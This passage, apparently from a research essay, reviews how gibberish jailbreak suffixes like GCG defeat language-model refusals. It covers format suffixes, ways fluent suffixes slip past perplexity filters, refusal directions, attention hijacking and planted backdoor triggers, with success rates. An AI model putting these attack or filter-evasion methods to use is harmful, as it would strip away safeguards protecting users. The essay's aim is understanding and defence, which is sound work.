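The last token mattered most. It was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation, as in ordinary writing. About a fifth of the tokens had no effect and could be removed. Some of the rest were filler, which the researchers could swap for many unrelated tokens without changing the output. Others were keywords, which they could replace only with closely related tokens, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The four authors also looked at each string alongside its continuation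 and marked the tokens that seemed important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others, so a person who knows the output can partly see how the string leads to it, though this is harder for someone who sees only the string.

Prompts designed to preserve a meaning contain a similar mixture of scrambled keywords and noise. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that draws similar replies, and that these counterparts also work on other models. Rakotonirina and colleagues quote one that most readers would guess is about stars, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". It makes several models more likely to explain how stars form than a normal question does.

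Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested how much information survives this kind of scrambling. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that two open models could turn back into the originals, then asked other models plain questions about the garbled versions. The texts described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original texts and 61% when the researchers only shuffled the words and inserted exclamation marks. On simple arithmetic problems, it scored 53% with the garbled versions, 95% with the originals and 25% with the shuffled ones. The garbled texts kept many of the original words, and the method did much worse when the researchers banned those words, so much of the hidden meaning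 consists of English words that a patient reader could also pick out.

These findings suggest that the strings aren't pure noise, but they provide little support for the override explanation. "Minnesota" indicates a topic without giving a reason to write about it. The experiments also mostly involved harmless sentences, and some used models that had never learned to refuse, so a suffix that defeats a refusal may contain something else.

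The strings are also fragile. In Cherepanova and Zou's detailed results, deleting or replacing one random token broke over 70% of the successful strings, and in their introduction they give a success rate below 20% after removing a token. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90%, and removing the punctuation from the strings for Llama-2 broke 97%. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that only about one token in five is dispensable, which roughly fits the single-token figure.

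Some of this sensitivity is a general property of language models. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted tokens one at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the model's continuations changed. The most influential token was often a punctuation mark, in both ordinary and gibberish prompts. In one pair of prompts for a small model trained on children's stories, deleting the final full stop changed the output by 14.8 on their scale for the English prompt and by 16.2 for the gibberish. The next most influential token scored 7.7 in the English prompt and 2.8 in the gibberish. The gibberish also relied more on tokens that are rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that models may have learned too little about these tokens, which would make them unusually effective during the search for gibberish prompts.

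### Suffixes built from harmless data

A more direct way to test whether a suffix can have a meaning is to give it one. In *Unleashing the Unseen* (2026, preprint 2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues built suffixes without using any harmful text. They had Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 harmless prompts in a single style, either as poems or as numbered lists, and used GPT-4 to remove any harmful or poor answers. They then searched for one suffix that would make the model answer every prompt in that style. Unlike GCG, their search adjusts the continuous numbers into which the model converts tokens, then replaces each set of numbers with the nearest real token.

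Both suffixes usually produced the format they were optimized for. On 500 other harmless prompts, Llama-2-7B answered in verse 88.4% of the time with the poetry suffix and in list form 87.0% of the time with the list suffix, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers then added the suffixes to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The model gave harmful answers to 67.8% of them with the list suffix and 0% with the poetry suffix.

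The two suffixes controlled the style of the model's answers about equally well. If any string that firmly controls the output could break a refusal, the poetry suffix should have worked too, so the difference must come from the style itself. Zhao and colleagues suspect that numbered points help because many harmful requests ask for step-by-step instructions. Numbered points may also help because a reply that begins with "1." has already started to answer, much like one that begins with "Sure", whereas a refusal can easily be written as a poem.

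The result varies with the model. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safeguards, the poetry suffix succeeded on 66.8% of the requests and the list suffix on 88.3%. The gap on Llama-2-7B remained when the researchers left the suffixes as continuous numbers, with success rates of 3.8% for poetry and 99.4% for lists. In the same test on Llama-3-8B, the rates were 5.4% and 93.6%.

Training GPT-4o on lists, with no suffix, also weakened its refusals, which supports the idea that the list format is what matters. Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on the harmless answers through OpenAI's public service. After training on the numbered lists, it answered 72.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on the poems and 0.5% after training on a random selection of ordinary harmless answers.

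These suffixes came from a search for a style, so they don't show that suffixes from an ordinary attack work the same way. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran their search on 1,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers, then added the resulting suffixes to harmless prompts. The best suffix made of real tokens, which succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, also produced bulleted answers to 78.6% of harmless prompts. Some suffixes left as continuous numbers made the model answer in the style of a BASIC computer program or repeat its own phrases. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't recognise a style for every suffix. The remaining suffixes may have no such feature, or one that people don't notice.

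### Features rather than bugs

Zhao and colleagues took their hypothesis from Ilyas and colleagues, who in 2019 described adversarial images as features rather than bugs. A feature is any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people notice it, while a bug would be a random flaw in one network. In a photo of a bird, the beak is an obvious feature and a faint texture may be a hidden one. An adversarial example changes the texture and leaves the beak alone.

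*Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses birds and bicycles to illustrate the experiment with a network trained only on adversarial examples. In its illustration, someone alters photos of birds just enough for a network to classify them as bicycles, and labels them "bicycle". They do the reverse with photos of bicycles, then train a new network on only these pictures. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network can still recognise ordinary bicycles. It can only have learned this from the faint alterations, so they must carry real information about what bicycles look like.

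The essay also describes evidence for the opposing view. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space with many dimensions. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but most of the axes of its learned boundary were wrong, so it would have misclassified some points on each sphere. These errors came from an imperfect fit, with no hidden pattern for the network to use. Each explanation may be right for different adversarial examples.

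The features argument carries over to text in part. The list suffix exploits a real regularity, since helpful answers often take the form of a numbered list. Liao and Sun found about 12,000 working strings per request for Llama-2-7B, which is easier to understand if many strings can activate the same few features. Duan and colleagues ran a rough equivalent of the bird and bicycle experiment by training models on garbled instructions paired with normal answers. A judge preferred these models' replies to those of models trained on the original instructions in 47% to 52% of comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the instructions made only a small difference to Llama-3-8B on a separate set of benchmarks. It scored 0.557 after training on the original instructions, 0.547 after the garbled ones and 0.516 after training with the instructions left blank. The gap between garbled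 and blank instructions was much larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 and 0.631.

The parallel with image classifiers is limited because the failures differ. A classifier that reports a bicycle in a photo of a bird is wrong about the photo, whereas a model that answers a harmful request in numbered points has understood both the request and the format but should not have answered. Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network responds to a pattern that people ignore, but not why that response should defeat a refusal, and the poetry suffix shows that it often doesn't.

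The argument also doesn't support the override explanation. A feature in this sense influences the network but not people, so calling a suffix a feature gives more reason to class it as an adversarial example. The argument only rules out the crudest version of the adversarial-example explanation, in which the strings are random glitches.

### Filters for improbable text

Gibberish has a practical weakness, which is that software can detect it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

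$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave a typical token a probability of one in four. Cherepanova and Zou report that the logarithm of perplexity on Llama-2-7B averaged 4.10 for ordinary prompts, 11.73 for their gibberish and 11.56 for random tokens. A typical token therefore had a probability of about one in 60 in the ordinary prompts and one in 120,000 in the gibberish. By this measure, the gibberish was about as unlikely as random tokens, although another statistic showed slightly more order in how its tokens followed one another.

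A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If it averages over the whole message, a long request can hide a short suffix. Given the averages above, a message of 1,000 ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 60, and adding 20 tokens of gibberish raises it only to about 70. A better filter checks the message in short windows, so the suffix gets its own score.

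Rando and Vaiter found that their strings had far higher perplexity than ordinary conversations, with no real overlap, and that the gap was even larger than for suffixes. They suggest that a classifier could catch such strings, though it would require extra computation. Their ordinary text came from conversations with GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show how often a filter would also reject harmless messages that contain unusual code or rare languages. Cherepanova and Zou mention other defences that rely on the strings being fragile, such as paraphrasing a message, splitting it into different tokens or removing its punctuation before the model reads it.

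### Readable suffixes with no cue

Attackers responded by searching for text that a filter would accept. One way is to add the suffix's own perplexity to the quantity that the search tries to lower:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) + \lambda \log \mathrm{ppl}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $\mathcal{L}$ is the GCG loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight the search gives to ordinary-looking text. At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain GCG. Another way is to have a second language model propose the candidates, as in the TAP attack. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes generating whole prompts with a model that can work backwards from a desired reply, with an optional penalty on high perplexity to favour prompts that look human.

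A readable suffix can easily pass a perplexity filter. In an example from *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), a suffix from an attack called AdvPrompter stayed below the threshold of a windowed filter throughout. The researchers caught it with a different test, which tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token and raises an alarm when unusual changes accumulate. So a readable suffix can still leave statistical traces of the search that produced it.

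Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to find inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. Adding a penalty for improbable text did not significantly change how interpretable people rated the results. The penalty favors tokens that tend to follow one another, but a string of such tokens can still have no clear point.

Even a readable suffix may contain no cue. Suppose a search produced the ending "and set it out in a table with the dates on the left". This gives nobody a reason to help with a harmful request. If it worked as a jailbreak, it would do so for the same sort of reason as the list suffix, and it would be as much an adversarial example as a line of broken code. The fake administrator's order that TAP produced in the experiment by Hofer and colleagues is also readable, and both would pass a perplexity filter, but the order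 contains a cue and resembles the pressure that people respond to.

Conversely, Duan and colleagues' method could, in principle, garble a doctor's urgent plea so thoroughly that no person would recognise it, while a model still extracted the main points. The garbled plea would not count as a cue, because the definition refers to human readers. Yet its effect on the model could depend on the plea, which would become visible once the plain text was restored. Gibberish is therefore good but imperfect evidence that an attack has no human counterpart, and readability is little evidence that it has one until someone has read the suffix and looked for a reason or a pressure in it.

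### How suffixes do on the first two tests

The first test of whether a jailbreak has a human counterpart is whether the input contains a cue, and gibberish suffixes fail it. Researchers have found at most topic words and fragments of formatting in these strings and, in some cases, an effect on the style of the answer. None of these is a reason or pressure to comply. Fluent suffixes need checking one at a time, because a search that favours natural language can produce an excuse or an order.

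The second test is whether the effect depends on the cue, so a string with no cue fails it automatically. The deletion experiments are still useful because they show what the effect does depend on. A cue such as a claim to be a doctor should work in many wordings, and removing a comma should make no difference. By contrast, most of Cherepanova and Zou's strings stopped working after losing a single token, and removing any one of most of the 20 tokens was enough.

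However, their experiment probably overstates how fragile jailbreak suffixes are. The model had to reproduce a whole sentence exactly, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers. A suffix that works on hundreds of requests must also tolerate considerable variation in the text before it, even if it can't tolerate changes to its own tokens.

The list suffix is the hardest case because its effect may survive rewording. An experimenter could replace it with a plain English instruction to answer in numbered points and see whether Llama-2-7B still complied with the harmful request. If it did, the jailbreak would depend on something a person can state and understand. But a request for numbered points is no more a reason to help with a crime than a request to begin with "Absolutely!".

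## Measurements inside the model

Deleting tokens from a suffix shows which ones matter, but not what they do to the network. With access to an open model, researchers can record the numbers it computes while producing a reply, then compare a gibberish suffix with a jailbreak in plain English. If the patterns match, a defender of the override explanation can argue that gibberish and a good excuse do the same thing to the model. A 2024 comparison found similar patterns, but a larger study of suffixes in 2025 found that gibberish works in an unusual way.

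### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Llama-2-7B has 32 of them. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and the final list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, a component called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, while everything else works on one token at a time. A suffix can therefore affect the text after it only through attention.

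The last few tokens of the chat template come directly after the suffix. They close the user's message and open the assistant's turn. The model begins its reply from the last of these tokens, so most studies measure activations there.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at the template tokens, and subtracted one average from the other:

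$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This produces a list of differences, $r$, for each layer and each template token. The researchers tested these lists on further instructions and kept the one that controlled refusals best. Geometrically, this list is an arrow pointing from the harmless average towards the harmful one, and they called it the refusal direction.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that activations were only two numbers long, with a harmful average of $(4, 5)$ and a harmless average of $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so an arrow of length 1 in the same direction is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new request with activations $x = (5, 10)$ lies $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$ units along this arrow. The experimenter can remove the refusal direction by subtracting those 11 units:

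$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} = (5, 10) - 11 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-1.6, 1.2)$$

The new activations lie zero units along the arrow, and whatever was at right angles to it stays the same.

Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token, refusals dropped sharply and the models wrote harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that it could not help because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most other test scores. Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. However, the models' scores on a test of truthfulness consistently fell.

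*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same technique to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing prompts the models refused with prompts they didn't. However, in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found signs that refusal in Llama-2-7B is spread over many layers and tokens, so it may be less concentrated than the phrase "a single direction" suggests.

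Arditi and colleagues then tested how a gibberish suffix affects activations along this direction. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen-1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the instructions alone and for those with a random string. With the working suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests.

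To find the source of the change, the researchers examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. They picked the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the harmful instruction, but when the suffix was present they drew on the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell. The researchers analysed only one suffix on one small model. They also say that they named the direction for its effect, and that it could represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

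### Jailbreak vectors

A refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of request. A jailbreak vector comes from comparing the same request with and without a jailbreak, and it is the average change in activations that one type of jailbreak causes. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed it as

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(a_{\text{jail}}(x) - a_{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

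where $D$ is a set of harmful requests, $a_{\text{jail}}(x)$ holds the activations for request $x$ with jailbreak type $j$ applied, and $a_{\text{base}}(x)$ holds those for the request alone. They measured at the end of the instruction, in a middle layer.

Their data covered 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, on two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. One type used a separate GCG suffix for each request, and another added the same suffix to all of them. The other types included role-play as an amoral character, requests in Italian, requests split into pieces, and rules such as never using a word of more than seven letters. The researchers built vectors mainly for the types that worked reasonably often. GCG succeeded on about 86% of requests with both Vicuna models, 59% with Qwen and only 13% with MPT, so they built no GCG vector for MPT.

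The researchers compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. All the vectors had a positive similarity to one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the jailbreaks had something in common. The changes caused by GCG also formed a separate cluster, even though the search had produced a different string for each request.

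The main experiment tested whether the vector from one type of jailbreak could stop jailbreaks of another type. For each type, the researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks that had not been used to build the vector. They reran these while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. All the vectors had the same length, and a random vector of that length served as a control. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still worked, averaged over 12 or 13 types. The row for the Italian vector is an average of the detailed results in Ball and colleagues.

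| Vector subtracted | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule against long words and punctuation | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article with a title | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Request translated into Italian | 36.2% | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

Subtracting the GCG vector stopped all 760 jailbreaks tested on the three models, including the role-play prompts. Vectors from most plain-language jailbreaks also stopped all or nearly all of the GCG attacks. On MPT, the vector from the fixed suffix left 1.8% of jailbreaks working. Adding the GCG vector to plain harmful requests caused jailbreaks for 79% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for the random vector.

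Ball and colleagues conclude that different kinds of jailbreak may work through a similar internal mechanism, but their results give some reason for caution. The Italian translation worked on only 0.85% of requests to Qwen, yet its vector stopped about 96% of the successful jailbreaks on that model. A vector built from a prompt that hardly ever works can't contain much of what makes jailbreaks work. So on Qwen the experiment can't distinguish a shared jailbreak mechanism from some general difference between a plain English request and an altered one. On Vicuna-13B the Italian vector did much worse than the GCG vector, so the evidence for a shared mechanism is better there.

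The random vector is also an imperfect control because it sometimes broke the model instead of restoring a refusal. With it, Vicuna-13B output only a blank line in response to every jailbreak of one type, so the vector appeared to stop them all.

A more basic problem is that subtracting a vector that lowers refusal adds refusal back. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model decline even to discuss yoga. Subtracting a vector that strongly lowers refusal should therefore stop a jailbreak regardless of how the jailbreak works. The table covers only harmful requests that had already succeeded, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score.

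The 25 types are also a poor sample of situational pressure. Most are rules about format, changes of language or spelling, or instructions to begin in a certain way. One presents the task as helping to train a classifier of inappropriate content, which is a respectable purpose, and a few declare the assistant free of its rules. None is close to the persuasion a con artist or a laboratory experimenter would use. Even if GCG shares a mechanism with these jailbreaks, most of them would not count as containing a cue.

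### How harmful the request appears to the model

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look harmless to the model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, and took the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. For a plain harmful request, the activations moved towards this direction by the end of the instruction. For successful jailbreaks, the movement was significantly smaller on most models. The reduction was greatest on Vicuna-13B and much smaller on MPT-7B.

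The size of the reduction didn't predict success, though. Hiding the harmful request among harmless writing tasks reduced the harmfulness signal most, but the version that asked for poems worked on only 30% to 63% of requests. On Qwen, a prompt that cast the assistant as an "evil confidant" reduced the signal less and worked on 97%. Ball and colleagues think this suggests that lowering perceived harm may be only one of several ways to cause a jailbreak, and they note that their evidence is correlational.

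At the end of the instruction, where the template begins, a model's activations also reflect whether it is about to refuse, so a low harmfulness reading there may only mean that the model is about to comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring at the last token of the user's message and the last token of the template in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

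The researchers first found that the models refuse less often when the closing template tokens are missing. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens. The researchers then looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's message, the model's internal states for these requests resembled its states for other requests that were equally harmful or harmless, regardless of how it responded. At the end of the template, they resembled its states for other requests that had received the same response.

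A second experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions play different roles. The researchers added a question to a harmless request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which is also a typical opening for a refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2.

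Zhao, Huang and colleagues applied this measure to prompts that had gotten past each model's refusals. The prompts used GCG suffixes, persuasive rewordings, or handwritten templates with a slot for the request. The table shows how many of these jailbreaks the harmfulness measure still grouped with the harmful requests.

| Model | GCG suffix | Persuasion | Handwritten template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
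| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

After a gibberish suffix, the models nearly always registered the request as harmful and answered it anyway. Persuasion more often changed how harmful the request appeared to them. Some of this difference comes from the prompts, since a suffix leaves the request's wording intact while persuasion rewords it. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests, flagged at least 97.8% of the suffix prompts and at most 17.8% of the persuasive ones. Even so, the models' internal states at the end of the user's message differed clearly between the two kinds of attack.

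These results complicate the analogy with people. In a situational override, a person still holds the norm but breaks it under pressure, as Milgram's visibly distressed volunteers did. Of the three kinds of attack, the suffix seems to fit this description best, because the model still registers the request as harmful and complies anyway. Persuasion looks more like Haslam and Reicher's account, in which the volunteers came to think that the shocks served a worthy cause. But the suffix contains no situational cue, so a gap between registering harm and refusing can't be evidence of pressure.

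Further training can produce the same gap without any pressure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness measure for those requests hardly changed.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that human-readable jailbreaks also differ in how they affect a model's internal signals. They tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns on Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt that gave the assistant an unrestricted persona kept the harmfulness signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. An attack in which a second model rewrites the request suppressed the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. Surprisingly, the rewriting attack succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so not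 every successful jailbreak suppresses that signal.

The harmfulness signal came back during the reply. Over the first 32 tokens, the persona and rewriting attacks produced a signal like that of ordinary harmful text, and the code attack produced a weaker one. By then the model had already committed to an answer. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that the two signals would rise together, both before and during the reply. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters on both models, which suggests that attacks exploit the gap between the signals. Their analysis of the signals did not include gradient-based attacks such as GCG.

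### How a suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied gibberish suffixes in much greater numbers. They ran GCG on Gemma2-2B to produce 1,200 suffixes and tried each on 741 requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in all. They measured a suffix's universality as the share of these requests on which it worked. Although each suffix was built for a single harmful request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

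The researchers first traced the route through which the suffix acts. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and used a technique called attention knockout to block the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, then checked whether each jailbreak still worked. The attack consistently failed when they blocked the flow to the closing template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked the flow to the words of the reply.

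A good suffix acts through the template tokens to do more than make the model begin with "Sure", which is all the GCG search optimizes for. The researchers repeated the test with a compliant opening already written into the reply, and blocking the suffix's route to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. These pre-written openings also worked better with the suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks.

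The researchers next ran the opposite experiment, called patching. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request. They reran the failed attacks, replacing the output of attention at the template tokens with the output from the successful ones. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also replacing the output at the first few reply tokens raised the success rate only slightly. Nearly all of the suffix's effect therefore passes through a few fixed tokens just before the reply.

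To measure how strongly a suffix controls those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues used what they call a dominance score. At each layer, the output of attention at the last template token is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. The score for a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

where $Y$ is the whole output of attention, $Y_T$ is the part that comes from group $T$, and $\lVert Y \rVert$ is the length of $Y$. The scores of all the groups add up to 1, so they work like shares, though a group whose contribution points against the total has a negative score.

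Suppose a harmful request ends in a row of exclamation marks. In one layer, to use invented numbers, the request might account for 0.50 of what the last template token receives, the exclamation marks for 0.10 and the template for 0.40. With a GCG suffix instead, the shares might be 0.05 for the request, 0.80 for the suffix and 0.15 for the template, so the last template token receives almost nothing about the request, although the request's words haven't changed. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that a group hijacks the context when its share is far higher than the others'.

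They compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of ending, using 30 harmful requests and averaging over the upper half of the layers:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant sentences, such as a historical fact
- instructions about style, such as answering in capitals
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
- a handwritten jailbreak that forcefully tells the model to begin with a yes and to cooperate

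The GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the others, including the handwritten jailbreak. They also strongly reduced the request's share, especially when the attack succeeded. In one example, the request's share began shrinking at about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15 onwards. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding that, with a single suffix, the attention of the heads that normally contribute to refusal shifted from the request to the suffix.

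These findings also help explain universality. For each of 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged dominance over 30 requests and compared the average with the suffix's universality. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Squaring 0.55 gives about 0.3, so dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality rank. The pattern held when the researchers used only attacks that had ended in refusal, so the correlation doesn't simply reflect the attacks' success.

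If a suffix works by crowding out the request, it doesn't need to be tailored to that request. This would explain why Zou and colleagues could find one string that worked on most requests, and why such a string could even do better than suffixes made for individual requests. The model can still answer the request because it draws on the earlier text, including the request, again for each token of its reply.

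Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the mechanism by reducing the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. On a test set chosen so that about 60% of the GCG attacks initially worked, the success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on general tests of ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

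Several of the studies fit a single account, though they used different small models. In this account, the model still represents a request with a suffix as harmful at the end of the user's message. Refusal normally forms a few tokens later, when attention carries information about the request to the template. With a suffix, attention mostly carries information from the suffix instead, so refusal doesn't form. No one seems to have tested the whole chain on one model with the same set of suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes, but not what that contribution consists of.

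### Different routes to the same result

Ball and colleagues found that gibberish and readable jailbreaks change activations in similar ways, while Ben-Tov and colleagues found that gibberish has an unusually strong influence on the last tokens before the reply. The findings don't conflict, because the first study measured the overall change at one point and the second traced where a change came from. Measuring the overall change doesn't reveal its cause, just as footage of an intruder walking through an open gate doesn't show whether the guard believed a false story or drank drugged coffee.

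Ball and colleagues selected jailbreaks that work, so some similarity at the end of the prompt is inevitable. A refusal and an answer start with different words, so any working jailbreak has to change the activations that determine the first word, and it usually has to move them in much the same direction. Earlier work found that jailbreak prompts look like harmless requests at the last template token, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be only because the model accepts both.

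Research on backdoors, a different kind of attack, shows how much similarity can arise in this way. A backdoor is a secret trigger that an attacker plants during training so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of triggers that made models answer harmful requests. The triggers included a made-up word, a random string of letters, text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, and particular sentence structures. The researchers measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused, which is almost the same as the calculation used to find a jailbreak vector.

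In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity between a made-up word and a literary style was still 0.6 to 0.8, higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Ball and colleagues found for most pairs of jailbreaks. Yet a reader would see nothing in common between these two triggers, and they work only because someone trained the model to respond to them. Iwahana and colleagues point out that the similarity may come partly from the similar outputs. The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because both triggers in a pair were trained into the same model for the same purpose, whereas nobody trained a model to obey GCG suffixes. Still, it shows that a similarity of 0.5 between two vectors is weak evidence that the two attacks work for the same reason.

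The evidence that gibberish takes a separate route has weaknesses too. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared it with only one kind of handwritten jailbreak, which orders the model to cooperate but offers no reason, so their measurements don't show how dominant a persuasive request would be. Chua and colleagues found that readable jailbreaks also differ among themselves, so an attack that takes a different route from a role-play prompt isn't necessarily an adversarial example. People also give way for different reasons, such as respect for an authority or a wish to avoid an awkward scene, and both would count as situational override.

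A fairer test would apply the same intervention to both kinds of attack at an earlier point in the process. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked most GCG attacks by weakening the strongest contributions to the template tokens, but they tested this only on GCG prompts. If it also blocked most attacks that make a false claim of authority in plain English, the two kinds of attack would share some of their mechanism as well as their result. If it didn't, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

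Even a shared mechanism wouldn't give gibberish a human counterpart. Measuring activations can help with only the second of the definition's three parts, whether the effect depends on the cue. For instance, an experimenter could check whether removing a claim to be a doctor restores the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal. This experiment seems worthwhile because the persuasion results suggest that rewording a request can change how harmful it appears to the model.

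### What small models cannot show

Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but ran their suffix experiment on a model with 1.8 billion. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion. These are all open models, and the leading commercial systems probably differ greatly from them in size and training.

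The findings also depend on which models were studied, because researchers can study how a suffix works only on models where it succeeds. Ball and colleagues had to leave GCG out on MPT-7B. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both of the models it studied, so the researchers used suffixes from another collection. Cakar and colleagues found that larger models resisted the attacks they could run with their limited computing power. It is therefore unclear whether larger models have the same weak point but it is harder to find, or whether their refusals depend less heavily on a few template tokens.

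The same question applies even more to reasoning models, which write out a long passage of working before they answer. In the main experiments here, the answer starts immediately after the template. Nobody seems to have traced the flow of attention in a reasoning model to find out why GCG succeeded much less often on Qwen3.5-4B when Li and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. Only the companies that own the leading closed models could make these measurements on them.

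## Controlled persuasion of language models

Researchers can test persuasion on the leading closed models, without access to their internals, by sending two versions of the same request and comparing the answers. Social psychologists test persuasion on people in much the same way. Such experiments on chat models have produced the strongest evidence for the override explanation. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of them. The experiment tested the seven principles of persuasion in *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers.

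### Seven principles and 126,000 conversations

The three models were GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, all with reasoning mode on. Every conversation asked for help with making a regulated drug or a drug ingredient. The researchers sorted substances from US government lists into six types and ran a pilot. From each type, they drew one substance for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which left room for compliance to rise or fall. Because of this selection, the rates don't show how often these models help with drug requests in general.

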